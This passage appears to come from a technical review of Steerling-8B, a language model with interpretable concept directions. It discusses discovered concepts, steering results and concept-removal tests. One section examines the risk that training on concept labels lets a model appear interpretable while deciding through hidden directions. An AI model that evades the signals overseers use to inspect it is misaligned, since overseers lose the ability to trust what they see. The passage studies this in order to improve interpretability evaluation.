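The study also leaves out the discovered concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one from the words its direction promotes most. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, typing errors, and words for "you" in six languages. Discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's embeddings, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. A language model rated both kinds about equally clear and useful, and Guide Labs concludes that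 the discovered concepts are "not filler".

The discovered concepts may still not be the only possible set. With 101,196 directions in a space of 256 dimensions, many combinations of them produce the same û, and another training run might produce different concepts. The known concepts are more constrained because they have labels, but 33,732 directions can't all be independent in 4,096 dimensions either. Each concept has a separate activation, but the directions must still overlap, although Madsen and colleagues argue that giving each concept its own direction avoids the overlap found in ordinary networks. Comparing several training runs, as Paulo and Belrose did for sparse autoencoders, would show which discovered concepts reappear.

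### Do the concepts drive the output?

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, raises the more basic objection that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if its reported concepts don't affect its decisions. The post calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it.

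The concept loss rewards activations that match the labels, whether or not the word predictor uses them. The main network could therefore learn to represent the labels in a few directions of h and use other directions, which end up in û and ε, to choose the next word. The concept activations would then be only an accurate probe. Dropout on ε only partly discourages this, because the network can still use û.

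Steering is the main evidence against the objection. To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the embeddings of the masked tokens in the later layers, then let the model generate text. They tested this on 72 random concepts. Mistral-Small rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are high.

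| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding a concept's direction clearly changes what the model writes. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) also found this in an earlier test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

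After the main training run, however, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never been steered during training and had no way to respond to steering. They added four short phases to mid-training in which they steered the model and rewarded it for activating the chosen concept and using words typical of it. In a comparison of two shorter runs, these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244, with almost no effect on the language tests.

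Steering also addresses only part of the objection. It shows that adding a concept's direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on the concept when nobody intervenes. Researchers can also steer ordinary language models, which have no concept module, by adding directions.

The more relevant test is to remove a concept. Nguyen describes deleting a concept's contribution in the concept module, using the example of a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Madsen and colleagues use a stronger method, which pushes the embeddings away from the concept and also directly lowers the logits of words associated with it. They lower only the logits that the concept would raise, because simply subtracting its contribution made unrelated words more likely. Removing a concept about publishing this way, for instance, made "breakpoints" more likely. Their method may be a good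 way to keep a topic out of a text, but it is weak evidence about causes, because lowering the logit of "publisher" makes the word rarer whether or not the publishing concept had led the model to choose it.

A more informative experiment would delete only the contributions that rank highest for a prediction, keep û and ε fixed, and compare the effect to deleting random vectors of the same length. It should also test whether the concept remains in û by checking whether the model still writes about the topic in other words.

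Guide Labs produced all these results and used Mistral-Small for most of them. Mistral-Small wrote the tags, named the concepts, and rated the labels, the alignment and the steered texts. If it tends to detect concepts where people would not, the same error could affect all of these steps. Guide Labs has released its own model, so other researchers can repeat the tests with human raters or a different judge.
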